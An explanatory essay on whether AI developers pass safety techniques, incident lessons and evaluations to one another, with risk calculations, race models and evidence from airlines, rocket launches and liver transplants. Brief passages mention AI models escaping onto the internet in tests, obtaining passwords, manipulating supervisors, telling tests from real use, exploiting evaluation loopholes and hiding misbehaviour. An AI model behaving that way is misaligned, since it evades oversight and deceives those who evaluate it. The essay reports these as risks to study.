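# Do AI developers learn from each other, and does it make later attempts safer?

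## What could make later AI developers safer than earlier ones

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build general-purpose AI systems that write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. They work in parallel and release new systems every few months. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think that a capable enough system could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its developer's intentions and nobody manages to stop it.

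Suppose one of these companies trains and uses a system of that kind, and the catastrophe does not happen. Then a second company trains and uses one too. If what the first company did doesn't lower the second's chance of failure, each company runs the full risk, and a danger that looks tolerable for one company adds up as more follow.

An *attempt* here is one developer's training and use of a new system capable enough that a failure could be catastrophic. *Failure per attempt* is the probability that a single attempt ends in the bad outcome under discussion. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI at or near the highest capability of the day. The boundary is loose, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose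 AI.

A safe first attempt is, on its own, weak evidence that the risk is low. If an observer thinks the first company's chance of failure per attempt is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the company has a 90% chance of coming through unharmed under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second. A safe attempt therefore lowers the observer's confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to about 48%. The second company would learn a lot more from finding out how the first one avoided failure.

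A shared practice doesn't prove that one company learned it from another. Two developers can find the same method independently, often because both have read the same earlier research. If a rival publishes a method that a developer would have found a month later anyway, the developer gains only that month.

### What can pass from one developer to another

Safety techniques, lessons from incidents and evaluation practices can all spread, and they do not spread in the same way.

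*Safety techniques* change the system or the controls around it. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer starts with a model trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Much of the method's appeal is that raters only have to recognise a good answer, without anyone defining one in advance. Relying on their judgement is also a weakness, because they can reward an answer that merely looks good. Other techniques filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use a second program to check a model's outputs and block some of them.

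*Lessons from incidents* are knowledge of what went wrong and why. For example, a developer might discover that a model got onto the internet during a test because engineers had left one network connection open. Any other developer with a similar test set-up could use that information the same day.

*Evaluation practices* are ways of finding out what a system can do, and tends to do, ideally before it does harm. In red-teaming, people search for a system's weaknesses, often by looking for inputs that make it do what its developer tried to prevent. Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outside evaluators. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

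Developers record much of this work in two kinds of document. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's testing, risks and safeguards. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires, usually written as "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place". Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

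An evaluation lowers the rate of failure per attempt only if the developer acts on a bad result. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did so in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies may have responded alike because good practice was spreading between them, or because they all ran into the same problem in the same year.

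The routes are mostly ordinary ones:

- Developers publish papers, system cards and frameworks, which their rivals read.
- Staff change employers and take their working habits along.
- An outside evaluator that tests several companies' models can bring to one company what it learned at another, as far as confidentiality allows.
- Industry bodies let competitors compare practices in private. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the main one.
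- A law can turn one company's voluntary practice into a duty for all.
- Companies also imitate each other with no exchange at all, because customers, recruits or journalists ask why one of them skips what another does.

Techniques spread easily through most of these routes because companies earn credit for publishing good methods. Incidents are harder to share because a company has to describe its own failure, and rivals, customers and courts may use the description against it.

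Competitors have some reason to share safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and that developers can share much of what they find with little loss of competitive advantage. The contributors include people from rival companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, but their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

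### A careful leader that passes its methods on

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine can endanger all of them. A racer who goes too fast may set off a mine, but if careful racers go too slowly, someone less careful may set it off instead. Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers can stay far enough ahead to find a safe path and then help or restrain the others.

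A longer analysis from the same year works through the idea using an imaginary company, Magma. Magma expects to be able to build "transformative" AI within a year, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other developers are unlikely to deploy anything comparable for at least six months, though one probably will within two years. Magma uses this lead to work on alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its developer intends, and on security, so that nobody steals the system.

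Magma also produces what Karnofsky calls public goods. It gathers evidence on how large the danger is, for instance by demonstrating that a model exploits security holes or manipulates its supervisors. It records which alignment methods work and which do not, and it offers briefings and training to others. Once it has a system it can trust, it uses that system to develop better alignment methods, including cheaper and easier ones that reluctant developers are more likely to adopt.

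The scenario also includes a hypothetical international agency that collects lessons from many companies and shares them. With enough authority, the agency could require any system above a given level of capability to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would have done if its developer had used the best known techniques, whoever invented them. A later developer would then start from the leader's best method. This is the clearest way in the scenario that the chance of failure per attempt could fall from one company to the next.

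Karnofsky wants developers to share selectively. A company might publish a method for avoiding misbehaviour, show evidence of a model's most impressive abilities only to careful parties, and keep the model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can more or less run the system. He concedes that these categories are hard to separate, because knowledge of how to make AI safe often overlaps with knowledge of how to make it powerful.

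Karnofsky thinks ordinary commercial incentives will not produce most of these steps. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he writes, the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many players might build a system without the extra 10%. He does not expect shared methods to be enough. He also wants monitoring of dangerous projects, and he wants careful developers to use their own safe systems for defence, for example by finding and patching security holes.

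Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he rejected the common view that all developers would like to slow down and race only because they feel forced to. If he is right, safety methods will be harder to spread, because a developer that isn't worried about the risks has less reason to adopt even a method that takes little time or money than one that wants to be careful but fears its rivals. Karnofsky still put the odds of things going well at roughly even, though he thought humanity was taking far more risk than it should.

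### Where the passing-on can fail

A developer may keep its knowledge to itself, out of commercial secrecy, fear of lawsuits or worry about helping attackers. Other developers may learn of a practice but not adopt it, because it takes time and money and nobody requires it. They may adopt it and find that it does not work on the next, more capable system. Or the practice may work, and they may respond by taking more risk, building or releasing something they otherwise would not have.

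There is fairly direct testimony that developers leave known methods unused. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best practices. In child safety, for example, they find that the science of keeping abusive images out of training data and detecting them afterwards is comparatively mature, and that progress now depends on standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, but this does not show that all twelve follow them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of findings for the international report, notes that companies' implementation can be mixed.

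Whether methods carry over to more capable systems is disputed. Karnofsky himself avoids speaking of "solving" the alignment problem. He expects a series of alignment problems for systems with different capabilities, and he accepts that measures that work at first may become less effective as systems advance. A method that spreads quickly between companies could therefore be out of date by the time the most dangerous attempts begin.

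People worry that safety work could encourage risk because it also improves the product. RLHF makes a model less likely to produce abuse and more likely to do what a paying customer asks. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats alignment as important both commercially and for safety, and describes four problems that could make alignment efforts increase large-scale risks. It does not conclude that these efforts are a bad idea, and it advises governments and other public-interest institutions to support the alignment work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse.

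### Learning without the catastrophe

After an air crash, investigators examine the wreckage and every airline can read what they find. Developers could not learn this way from the worst AI failures. If a system kills or permanently overpowers the people who would have to learn from it, they cannot make a safer next attempt. The same is largely true of any irreversible failure, because even an excellent report on its cause would come too late.

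Some catastrophes would leave survivors with working institutions. If criminals used an AI system to shut down a country's power grid, other developers could study the case and change their safeguards, though only after terrible harm. But the outcomes that worry Karnofsky most would leave nobody to study them, so developers will never have a past case to learn from. The absence of past cases also can't show whether developers have been careful or lucky.

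Developers have to learn from smaller failures and near misses. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when a model obtains passwords it should not have but doesn't use them. Near misses are useful because they can have most of the same causes as a disaster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes them in its account of incident reporting, along with security breaches and information about threats. According to the paper, reporting does not prevent the original hazard, but it can limit further harm, expose weaknesses in existing controls and guide corrections that reduce future risk. The paper also finds that structural limits in current reporting constrain its use for frontier AI.

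A reporting system can easily overlook a near miss, since no injured party complains. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate criteria for whether an official reporting channel and a legal duty to report exist, and for whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or early signs of major risks. A channel limited to completed accidents would leave out most of the events developers can learn from before a catastrophe.

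Developers can also produce failures on purpose. Karnofsky suggests training models to show particular dangerous behaviours, while keeping them too weak to do real damage, so that researchers can study the behaviours and show them to sceptical colleagues elsewhere. Red-teamers similarly try to provoke failures in ordinary models.

All of this depends on people seeing failures, which is getting harder. Karnofsky worries that developers who train a model out of visible misbehaviour may unwittingly train it to hide misbehaviour and to act only when nobody can stop it. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer that sees fewer near misses than it did a year ago may therefore have a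 safer system, or one whose failures its tests no longer catch.

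## How fast the chance of failure must fall

Suppose the first of twenty attempts has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. If developers learn nothing along the way, the risk stays at 5% per attempt, and the chance that at least one of the twenty ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Whether developers learn quickly enough depends on how much each attempt lowers the risk of the next and how much total risk people are willing to accept.

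### A learning curve for failures

A simple model of learning has the nth attempt fail with probability p1 × n^(−b), where p1 is the first attempt's chance of failure and b sets the speed of learning. Nobody learns when b is 0, and when b is 1 the tenth attempt is a tenth as risky as the first. Each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies the risk by 2^(−b), cutting it by about 29% when b is 0.5, by half when b is 1 and by three quarters when b is 2.

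Economists use the same kind of curve to describe how the cost of a product tends to fall as a factory makes more of it. Airlines and nuclear plants have accident records long enough for researchers to estimate learning rates, but nobody has such a record for catastrophic AI failures, so the values of p1 and b used here are illustrative.

To get the total risk, multiply together the chances that each attempt goes well and subtract the result from 1. With p1 at 5%, this gives:

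| b | Risk of the 20th attempt | At least one failure in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In endless attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 32% | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 17% | 23% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The last column depends on whether S, the sum of the individual probabilities, is finite. When those probabilities are small, the total risk is close to 1 − e^(−S). If S grows without limit, a failure is certain sooner or later. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, although slowly, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never passes 1.65. On this curve, S stays finite only when b is above 1. At b = 1.5, the total risk levels off at about 12%.

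For any realistic number of attempts, the early attempts affect the total chance of failure much more than that threshold does. At b = 1, a failure is certain eventually, but the total chance only reaches about one half after a million attempts. At b = 2, the first attempt alone contributes five of the eight percentage points, and later learning can't remove them.

Keeping the total risk over twenty attempts to 10% therefore requires b to be about 1.6, which means the risk per attempt must fall by two thirds each time the number of attempts doubles. Learning between developers can't keep the total to 3%, because the first attempt alone exceeds that limit, so the first developer would have to be safer.

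The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Developers use similar methods, so all of their systems could have the same flaw. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared method has a fatal flaw, and that every attempt fails if it does and succeeds if it doesn't. Each attempt still has a 5% chance of failure, but the chance of at least one failure in twenty is also 5%, instead of 64%. Shared flaws can lower the chance of at least one failure, but they also make copying less useful, because a follower that copies the leader's method copies its flaws too. Twenty safe attempts with one method are weaker evidence of safety than twenty with different methods.

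### When each system is more dangerous than the last

The curve assumes that every attempt is equally difficult. But developers keep building more capable systems, which can do more damage and may be harder to control.

Suppose each generation is 1.3 times as hazardous as the one before, but learning removes a fifth of the hazard each time. The hazard still rises by 4% per generation, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. With one attempt per generation, the risk per attempt climbs from 5% to about 10.5% over twenty generations. The chance of at least one failure reaches 79%, which is higher than it would be with no learning and no added difficulty. To keep the hazard from rising, learning would have to remove about 23% of it per generation.

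Even fast learning can fall behind rising difficulty if the learning slows over time, as it does on the curve above. With b = 2 and the same 1.3-fold rise in difficulty, the risk falls from 5% to about 0.5% by the eighth attempt, then climbs to 1.8% by the twentieth. An observer at the eighth attempt would have seen seven improvements in a row and would have no obvious reason to expect the risk to rise.

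The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes both forces in a model of competing AI companies. The danger in any month rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. In the version Gan works through, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But capability accelerates, so three quarters of the danger in an 18-month run comes in the last three months, and three months of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger by only about 23%.

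Safety knowledge in this model grows with time, whether or not anyone makes another attempt. So twenty attempts crowded into one year would benefit much less from each other than twenty spread over ten years. Gan took several of the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't offer them as estimates of the real risk.

### When some developers do not use the fix

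The average chance of failure can fall sharply even if a few developers have learned nothing. Suppose ten developers each make one attempt, and eight of them use a fix that cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. The average falls from 5% to 1.8%, but the two developers without the fix account for more than half of the remaining risk (10 of the 18 percentage points summed across all ten).

In the same example, the average risk would fall to 1% if the last two developers adopted the fix, or if the fix were improved so that the eight who already use it had no risk at all. Once most developers have a decent method, getting the rest to use it can be worth just as much as perfecting it and may be easier, though technically minded people tend to think of better methods first.

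This assumes all ten are equally likely to build a dangerous system. The two without the fix matter less for now if they are years behind, and more if they make more attempts than the others.

### When the fix arrives too late

A follower also has to adopt the fix in time. The *capability lag* is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. The *adoption lag* is how long a follower takes to adopt a safety practice after the leader does. If the leader has a fix in place when it reaches a dangerous capability, the fix protects a follower only if the adoption lag is no longer than the capability lag.

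Suppose the leader reaches the capability in January. A follower reaches it in July and adopts the fix in October, so it runs the system for three months without the fix. If it had still adopted the fix in October but not reached the capability until the following January, it would have had the fix from the start.

A follower can therefore become less safe even if it adopts safety practices as quickly as before. If published research or cheaper chips shorten its capability lag from six months to four, its unprotected period grows from three months to five. Theft is the worst case, because someone who steals the leader's weights has almost no capability lag and may have no interest in the safeguards the leader built around them.

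The leader may also need time to find the fix. If that takes two months, a follower six months behind has only four months left to adopt the fix. Both lags differ between companies and between practices, so the same follower might be early with one safeguard and late with another.

### How little a safe record proves

If all twenty attempts go well, that is not strong evidence that the risk was low or that developers had learned to control it.

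Twenty safe attempts in a row can't rule out a constant failure rate of nearly 14% at 95% confidence, because at that rate all twenty would still go well about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the rate is likely to be that high. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 safe attempts in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299, but there may never be that many developers.

It is just as hard to tell whether anyone is learning. If the first attempt has a 5% risk and nobody learns, the chance that all twenty attempts are safe is 36%. With b = 1 it is 83%. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely should put about 70% on learning after seeing twenty safe attempts, so the record is only weak evidence of learning. It barely helps distinguish b = 1 from b = 2, because twenty safe attempts are likely under both.

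Researchers can notice a trend much sooner if they count near misses, because there are more of them than catastrophes. If a certain kind of near miss happens ten times as often as a catastrophe, researchers have roughly ten times as many events to count. They do have to assume that this ratio stays about the same, which it won't if systems get better at hiding their misbehaviour.

### When a safety gain invites more risk

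These calculations all assume that developers take the same risks whatever methods they use. That assumption would be false if developers took more risks because a safety improvement had made each risky act less dangerous, which is called *risk compensation*.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine this with a model of two rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Each state wants to be the first to successfully use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which the other can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round.

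In each round a state can wait or deploy a version no more powerful than its knowledge allows. A more powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state at level 2, for example, can deploy a level-2 version that it only just understands or a level-1 version that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

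In the model, the payoff is 0 for winning and −1 for each side if there is a disaster. Losing lowers a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, so even bitter rivals prefer losing to a disaster. A state that waits can learn and deploy more safely later, but its rival might win or cause a disaster in the meantime.

Suppose researchers make the most powerful version safer. Each use is then less likely to end in disaster, which lowers the total risk if the states behave as before. But the improvement also makes that version more attractive, so a state that had been waiting may decide to use it. Its rival then has more reason to hurry too.

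One of the examples has fairly low enmity, at 0.3, and starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. The well-understood version has a 5% chance of disaster each time a state uses it. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version each can build:

- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard catches up before anyone has mastered the technology, they both use the safer version.
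- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader uses its safer version and the laggard waits, but both switch to the most powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

In the example, when the most powerful version has a 22% chance of disaster per use, the chance that the race ends in disaster is only about 4%, because neither state uses that version. If researchers cut the 22% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%, roughly four times as high, even though the technology is safer.

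Once the risk per use is below about 17%, further improvements do lower the total risk, because the states are already taking every risk open to them and can't respond by taking more. Cutting the risk per use to 10% brings the total down to about 11%, and cutting it to 5% brings the total to about 5%. This is still slightly higher than the 4% at the start, when both states were too frightened to use the technology.

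More hostile states use the risky version sooner, so safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high. Between friendlier rivals, a small improvement is more likely to backfire because they have more caution to give up. Even so, lower enmity never increases the total risk in this model.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a laggard can be the most dangerous player. It waits unless it is close enough to have a chance and badly wants to win. Then it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This complicates the timing condition above, because a longer capability lag gives a follower more time to adopt safety practices but may also make it more desperate.

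Karnofsky's careful leader wants to give its safety methods to everybody, but in the model this could backfire, because a partial fix might persuade a cautious rival to go ahead. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to lower the total risk, or should work on making a less powerful version safer instead. Waiting could be sensible for a weapon nobody has deployed, but if rivals are already using a system, withholding a fix would leave them more dangerous.

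The jump from 4% to 17% also depends on states having only a few versions to choose from, so that a small change in safety can cause a large change in behaviour. The increase in total risk also requires particular conditions, including a weaker version that is quite safe and moderately effective.

### How much of a safety gain survives

A related model lets companies trade safety against performance more gradually. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app with Robert Trager, one of the model's designers. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* page introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

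In the model, a curve shows the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the whole curve, so a company could keep the same performance and become safer. It could also use some of the improvement to raise performance and get ahead of its rivals. If every company does this, competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

Companies that already operate near the limit of performance cannot respond to a safety breakthrough by taking more risks, because more performance would cost them too much. The breakthrough just makes them safer. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, since cautious companies have more room to respond by taking risks.

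Modeling Cooperation does not expect safety research to increase risk overall. In this model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the race has a particular mathematical form, which the group thinks is highly unlikely in practice. The three people who wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, including Trager, all helped design this model. They have found that developers can undo some or all of a safety gain under fairly broad conditions, but that total risk rises only under narrow ones.

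Gan estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when companies respond by racing faster. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. They start with half of it in capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe, a deliberately grim scenario. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies don't change their pace, the risk falls to 63%. But the companies respond by raising capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the risk ends up at 66%. Across this and larger improvements, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

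That would leave most of the benefit in place. In the earlier example, a fix cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. If developers gave back 30% of that gain, the chance of failure would be 2.2%, and anyone who had planned on 1% would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

In Gan's model, companies can't choose how much to spend on safety, and each picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race. They care only about their own future profits, taking into account the chance that a catastrophe wipes those out. Real companies could respond more or less strongly than these do.

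The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, companies race when the market is large enough, even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, and dividing the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. A learning curve treats the number of attempts and the risk of each as separate, but in this model a more crowded industry means both more attempts and riskier ones.

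### Knowing how far rivals have got

Much of the safety knowledge that developers publish also reveals what their systems can do. A system card that reports tests for dangerous abilities gives rivals a fairly good idea of how advanced the model is.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study how information about rivals' capabilities affects a race between states. They compare races in which no state knows any state's capability, each knows only its own, or all know everyone's. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader, but those that learn they are close may cut safety sharply to gain a small edge.

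Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If the outcome is mostly luck, cutting corners gains very little, so the race is safe whatever the states know. If a small lead helps moderately, public information is safer than private information. Public information is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Openness looked worse in an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's assumptions that the more capable side always wins and that only the winner's safety matters, which they consider unrealistic. They point out that leading AI companies have published capability results and still invested heavily in safety research, which the older model did not predict.

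Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the risk in their model. This makes a laggard more careful, since its choices now matter even if it loses. But it also makes everyone more willing to leave safety to others, and this second effect is stronger. They caution against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

A more recent paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models information over time. Two profit-seeking companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Meanwhile, safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate that neither company controls. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If that company goes above it, both face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

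The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety does. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. The outcome depends on the hazard above the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, because each company gains by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing can't. Between those values, either can last, depending on how each company expects the other to respond.

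With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the same hazard everywhere above the threshold, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race at a hazard of 0.4. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.75, the cut-offs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the companies can pace themselves at that same hazard. They gain less by racing because they can grow at three quarters of full speed without any risk.

This result is encouraging because a faster flow of safety knowledge rewards waiting, which makes developers more careful. But a measure that only makes recklessness less dangerous can encourage it. Suppose g stays at 0.5, and someone finds a way to lower the hazard above the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. Companies that might have paced themselves at no risk now race instead, and if they race for ever, a disaster is eventually certain.

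Companies can also hide their progress. If rivals see it only after a delay, a company that breaks away can build a lead before anybody responds. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead would be worth three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay. If the risk is below the lower cut-off, no amount of monitoring can sustain pacing.

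*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same economists, models two companies that each suspect the other may be a type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both companies would rather have stopped together. Karnofsky's view that some developers race because they aren't worried makes this result more worrying, since such a rival would behave much like the type that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

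*Racing to Ruin* assumes that safety methods never improve. The danger comes only from advancing, so the companies can only choose when to stop. The paper is therefore a poor guide to how developers learn from each other, but a useful warning about what happens if learning stalls.

### From states to companies

The papers by Stafford and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues are about governments competing for military or political advantage, but some of their reasoning also applies to AI companies. Stafford and colleagues think that similar dynamics arise between technology firms. Their main results still hold when there are more than two players or when a disaster mainly harms whoever caused it, and both changes make the model more like an industry.

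The finish line is harder to apply to AI companies. In their model, the winner gains a decisive advantage and the race ends. An AI company that releases the best AI model usually keeps the lead for a few months, and its customers can switch to a rival afterwards. Gan's model is closer to this, since a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee a win. Developers have less reason to cut corners when the race is less decisive. But a company may behave much more like one of the states if it believes that the first very capable system will give its owner lasting power.

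Companies are also subject to governments, while the institutions over states are much weaker. A regulator can require a safeguard, a court can make a careless company pay damages, and an agreement between companies can become law. Companies still have an incentive to race, but they have ways to restrain each other that the two states in the model do not.

It is unclear whether risk compensation should be stronger or weaker between companies than between hostile powers. Losing a market is less frightening than losing to a hostile power, so enmity is probably lower between companies. In the model, small safety gains are most likely to backfire when enmity is low, but only if some company is limiting the risk it takes. If companies already build and release the most capable systems they can, they have little extra risk left to take, and a better safety method should make them safer. If a company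 has a system that it considers too dangerous to release, a partial fix could persuade it to release the system.

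## How airlines, launch companies and nuclear plants learned from each other's failures

Airlines, railroads, launch companies, banks and nuclear operators have failed often enough for researchers to check whether failures made them safer. Most of these studies find that organisations improve after their own accidents. Fewer studies test *learning from others' failures*, meaning a change in one organisation's safety record that follows accidents at other organisations. One AI developer's attempt would make the next developer's attempt safer only if this kind of learning took place.

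It is hard to measure how much companies learn from each other's failures. If an airline has fewer accidents in the years after a rival's crash, its managers may have read the investigators' report and changed their procedures. But the airline may also have bought better aircraft, or a regulator may have forced every airline to make the same change.

### What rocket failures teach

Orbital launches suit this research because failures are hard to hide. *Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) used the industry's record to estimate each launch's chance of failure from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. It found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

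Desai illustrates the difference with two space shuttle flights in *How Failure Can Lead to Long-Lasting Knowledge*, a news report on the research. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off during the launch of Atlantis, but the shuttle returned safely. A few months later foam hit the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. Only the disaster led to a large-scale search for causes. Investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

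This is discouraging for anyone hoping that AI developers will learn from small failures. Comparing failures with successes also can't show, on its own, whether one launch company learns from another's explosion. The usual method may not be able to measure learning from failure at all.

### A method that finds learning in random numbers

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the method on made-up data. Its simplest example has 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so there is no learning. The usual regression predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Here it estimates that each past failure cuts the chance of the next one by about three percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 1%.

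The error comes from the order of events. The attempts up to and including the first failure are all successes except the last, so within this group the risk appears to rise as successes accumulate. The count of past failures then goes from zero to one, and a new run begins, usually with successes. In the regression, the failure therefore appears to have made the organisation safer.

Standard significance tests are also not valid for running totals, because a running total permanently keeps the effect of every past random event. In random data, the tests give a significant result far more often than the 5% of the time they should.

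The paper also analyzes more than 111,000 American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. When the usual method is applied to a subset of these records, hospitals appear to learn from deaths, but the effect is only about half as large as when a computer assigns the deaths at random. A better method is to test whether a death changes the outcome of the next few operations. By that test, if a patient died within a day, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base rate of about 1%. This is the opposite of what learning would produce, although the estimate is imprecise.

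The paper lists the launch, railroad and airline studies among those that use similar methods, but it doesn't claim to refute them, because each differs from the standard regression in ways that might reduce the error. It also looks only at learning from one's own failures. The error caused by the order of events shouldn't affect estimates of learning from others, because a rival's failure doesn't end a company's own run of successes. But the industry's running total of accidents rises every year, as do the quality of equipment and the number of rules, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

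Researchers who watch people at work are also less optimistic. The paper quotes Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason not to report what went wrong.

### Airlines and the variety of accidents

After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. Whatever part the deflector played in the crash, two closely regulated airlines flying the same aircraft had differed over a safety change for five years. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives this as an example of how unevenly airlines learn.

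Haunschild and Sullivan collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, while an incident is less severe but affects or could affect safety. Two people sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence. The researchers then measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years and compared that with its later record.

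The variety of an accident's causes was measured as −Σ P ln P, where P is the share of causes in each category. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. An accident with one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores higher, at 1.10, because each cause is in a different category.

Airlines with more varied accidents had fewer accidents and incidents later. The average rate was about 4 per 100,000 departures. The rate was 0.88 lower for airlines one standard deviation higher in the variety of causes within each accident, and 1.66 lower for those one standard deviation higher in variety across their accidents. The number of past accidents mattered much less. One standard deviation more of them went with a rate about 0.2 lower, and this effect was no longer statistically clear once the model included variety across accidents.

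One airline executive's story suggests why. A plane at his airline had an accident after the pilot took off without de-icing it. Within a year, one of the airline's maintenance crews forgot to replace the covers on an engine part, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The two accidents looked unrelated until the airline asked what they had in common and found a culture of leaving on time. If both had been pilot errors, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

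Variety in an airline's own accidents helped mainly airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets, which were usually larger, did not benefit from it, but only they improved as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that regulators may put more pressure on airlines with mixed fleets, which are also more likely to have departments that analyse other airlines' accidents. If AI companies are similar, large developers with safety teams would learn more from others than small newcomers would.

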